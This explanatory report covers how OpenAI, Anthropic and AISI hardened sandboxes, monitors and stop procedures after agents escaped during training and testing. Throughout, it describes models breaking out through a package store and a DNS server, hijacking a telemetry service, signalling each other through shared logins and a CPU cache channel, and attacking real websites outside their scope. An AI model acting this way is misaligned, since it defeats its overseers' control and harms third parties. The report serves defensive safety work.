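OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through a package store they needed for their work. In August 2026 OpenAI barred high-risk work from reaching the internet, directly or through another service, and allowed it only a cache of saved pages. Other research could still fetch live pages in approved cases. By October the company had ended live web access in all training of its most advanced models, according to *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (Constantin, 2026). The models now practise searching and browsing on stored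 copies of real web pages.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes how the company had its strongest models attack the new arrangement. The system kept some outside links because it still has to send out performance figures and logs and check identities. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) reports that in one test, agents got past a block on the service that collects performance figures and made it contact outside addresses for them. This was the same kind of failure as the one in the package store. Isolation and monitoring also conflict, because staff can't monitor a sandbox that has no connection to anything.

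These measures mostly take labour. In April, Anthropic began a security drive that temporarily took about 150 product engineers off their usual work. As part of the drive, the company retired shared internal services and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. It overlooked the test environments of outside partners, where all four of Anthropic's incidents took place.

### Two layers between the sandbox and the internet

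OpenAI now controls network access separately at the sandbox and at the cluster of machines around it. It has also added controls meant to prevent a compromised program from changing its own network limits. If the sandbox and cluster settings were each wrong in one run out of 100, and the mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in one run out of 10,000.

Mistakes in different safeguards are often related, though. On July 9 OpenAI's network filter stopped an agent that had taken over its whole virtual machine, which is a good reason to keep the filter outside the sandbox. But the agent then got out through the package store, and a second filter that also allowed access to the store would not have stopped it.

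On September 20, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its plans, a model in training reached the internet through a badly configured DNS server, which translates web names into addresses. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused its most advanced training for 11 days. The company was still installing its new controls in late August, so a second layer might have closed this gap, but there is no comparison of one layer with two to confirm this.

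### Nothing shared between runs

OpenAI's agents used a shared login to leave notes for one another, and in June they also used it as a first step to making themselves administrators of the store. Removing the login in July did not stop them from communicating, because they could still create folders without it.

The public internet can also act as a shared store, so putting each run on its own machine does not isolate the runs from each other if they have open internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a login token that another company's agent had left in public view.

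Even agents with no network and no shared files may be able to communicate. In OpenAI's October tests, two agents in separate virtual machines on the same physical computer exchanged messages through the processor's cache, the kind of timing channel that seL4's developers are trying to close. 虎嗅网 notes that in most of these tests the agents had hints about where to look or how to encode a message, so the tests show that the channel works but provide little evidence of how often agents would find it unaided. OpenAI now monitors for such signals. Giving each agent its own physical computer would close the channel, but few operators would pay for that to stop such a small flow of data.

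### Virtual machines for risky code

OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code written by models to run inside virtual machines, and Anthropic has moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to stronger isolation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also applies the stronger isolation to software that an agent could take over when the software processes its output. This matters because coding agents such as Cursor's escaped through trusted programs that opened files the agents had written.

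The argument for using virtual machines instead of containers is that kernel flaws have exposed every container on a host. Researchers have tested agents against both, but with different models and weaknesses, so the results can't show how much safer a virtual machine is.

OpenAI showed the limits of this measure by attacking its own sandboxes. Agents combined several bugs to escape from the small virtual machines that held them, and the company sent fixes to the Linux kernel and to three container or sandbox projects, including gVisor. The exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. According to Constantin, OpenAI found no easy way out that its monitors would miss, but it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about.

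Virtual machines need more memory than containers, but switching to them caused OpenAI more difficulty than the extra memory did. In August, many training and testing jobs for its Astra models were still on hold because they did not yet meet the new standard.

### Checks before each run

A simple test of the network connection would probably have prevented Anthropic's four incidents. Irregular, the outside tester that built the environments involved, also ran exercises for OpenAI that were accidentally connected to the internet. In one of them, a fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and an OpenAI model broke into the real website.

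Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- By default, run the test in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. Keep the access keys outside the sandbox and verify the configuration before every evaluation.
- Have the model look for weaknesses in the configuration and then try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The model must stop and report if it succeeds.
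- Confirm that every task has a solution.
- State the targets, the permitted actions and the network limits in the prompt.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end the run if it leaves its scope.

Anthropic says it follows the same practices itself. The practices don't apply to customers who use models with the normal safeguards. In August, OpenAI announced a review of its arrangements with testers, covering isolation, credential handling and the conditions for stopping a test.

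Checks are much better at finding an open connection than an unknown flaw. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped in July, but the tests missed the zero-days in the package store. Asking a capable model to escape is a harder test, but one failed attempt is weak evidence when the real evaluation may consist of thousands of runs, so Anthropic recommends testing at length beforehand. Settings also change between checks, so OpenAI is building tools that repeat its tests automatically.

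Ready-made sandboxes can reduce how many settings each evaluator has to get right. AISI published its Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit for evaluating agents safely in August 2025. The evidence for the toolkit is customary, meaning that it reflects accepted practice. No sandbox software would have prevented AISI's own incident in 2026, because AISI had granted the internet access on purpose.

### Monitoring, and who may stop a run

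Anthropic tested several of its safeguards on the records of its first three incidents. One safeguard, auto mode, would have blocked much of what two of the models did. A separate monitor reviews records afterwards.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied | Result of the later review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Flagged about 1% of actions |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
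| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged the incident, but probably only because the model described the harm itself |

Auto mode denies an action but lets the agent continue, so the percentages don't directly measure how much harm it prevents. In a few reruns, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action after a denial and was denied again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company. Auto mode performed poorly on the internal research model, perhaps because the model's attack looked like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode is instructed not to block.

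Anthropic's filters against hacking requests did best. They flagged more than 40% of the turns in every transcript, and a single flag is enough to end a session. Anthropic also has a new live monitor that blocks an attempted escape before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The monitor reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents, but Anthropic built it afterwards and knew what to look for.

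OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This calculation also covers a known attack, and the same monitors may miss an unfamiliar one.

Alerts help contain an agent only if someone acts on them. OpenAI's staff saw what the agents were doing in June and let the run continue. On July 19 they began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On July 19 that would have meant a pause by about 12:33. The rule also shifts the burden of proof, which in June fell on whoever wanted to stop.

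According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Where there is no automatic stop, the human decision now takes longer than the halt itself, and detection can take longer still. AISI contained its incident within about an hour of noticing unusual data transfers, but the evaluation had started three days earlier.

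OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running it, though the figure varies a good deal between tasks. At that rate, monitoring would add about $200,000 to the cost of a test that uses $1 million of computing. The company accepted this cost, and by November it was monitoring all internal use of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

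### Tasks without a solution

Tasks that no OpenAI model had solved dominated the agents' message board, but the incident can't show how many agents would have stayed in the sandbox if OpenAI had removed those tasks.

In a simulation, Anthropic gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could not finish without probing or breaking a simulated boundary. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs and Opus 5 in 15%, while Mythos 5.1 never did. The simulation had no matching set of solvable tasks, so it doesn't show whether removing the impossible ones would reduce these attempts.

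Finding faults in training environments takes a lot of work. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems, including broken tasks and scoring loopholes. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings. Removing every unsolved task would also spoil a test of hacking ability, because some of those tasks are too hard only for today's models, and solving them would show that the next model had improved.

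Some impossible tasks will therefore remain, so an agent needs an acceptable way to stop. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The means of stopping also has to work. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to end its task eight times and could not.

### Instructions about scope

Instructions have some of the best experimental evidence and take almost no effort to add. When Anthropic reran the Opus 4.7 incident, a notice that access was not permitted made the model leave the real company's site alone more often, and a firmer note in the user's part of the conversation made it do so in every rerun.

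Anthropic now tells its partners to phrase a limit as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than a claim, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, the model has no rule to follow and some reason to think the real systems it meets are simulated.

Both partial and complete instructions can fail to contain agents. AISI's prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not, but it didn't specify how they were allowed to use the open internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause of its incident. OpenAI's instructions were complete, limiting agents to the intended vulnerability, but hundreds of them still attacked Hugging Face.

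### OpenAI's hundredfold reduction

After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model working on ExploitGym tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the harness and system prompt (the standing instructions given before a user's request) from one of OpenAI's products. In its technical report, OpenAI says in one place that the harness was ChatGPT's and in another that it was from Codex, its coding agent.

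A reduction this large would be remarkable for such an easy change, but OpenAI gives only the ratio, not the original rate or the number of runs. "Can drop" may also describe the best result rather than a typical one. Suppose one agent in ten originally tried to attack something outside its task. A hundredfold reduction would bring that down to one in 1,000, so a test with 20,000 agents would still produce about 20 attempts.

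The figure also doesn't separate the effect of the harness from that of the prompt, so another developer can't tell which to copy. It measures what models tried to do, and the sandbox itself was unchanged. It also doesn't show that the reduction would hold if many other agents on a message board were urging an attack, which is how many agents came to join the July attack. The experiment supports using production instructions in tests where possible, but it doesn't support relaxing the network controls.

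### Realism against containment

Tests of hacking ability often have to leave out the safeguards that performed best on past incidents. Anthropic's filters reacted within the first 7,000 tokens of each incident, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. If the filters had been on, the model could not have done the exercise, and its developer would have learned nothing about what a thief could do with an unprotected copy.

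Internet access involves a similar choice. AISI allowed it so that agents could download their own tools and work more like human attackers. An offline test may underestimate a model that is good at finding and adapting published work. A developer who relies on that estimate may then release the model with weak safeguards.

Evaluators can avoid part of this conflict by identifying which kind of realism a test needs. Agents that need tools can get them from a store filled in advance, and agents that need to practise research can use saved web pages. Neither substitute works if the test depends on live services that respond to the agent's actions. Evaluators can imitate those services, but a model may detect the imitation and behave differently.

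Both companies have moved towards containment. Anthropic ended live internet access in all its internal evaluations on October 9, two weeks before OpenAI announced its own change for training. For outside evaluations that need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. This is demanding because a monitor has to detect the harmful action before it takes effect. In Anthropic's records, the same kind of attack looked very different to a monitor depending on what the model had written about it.
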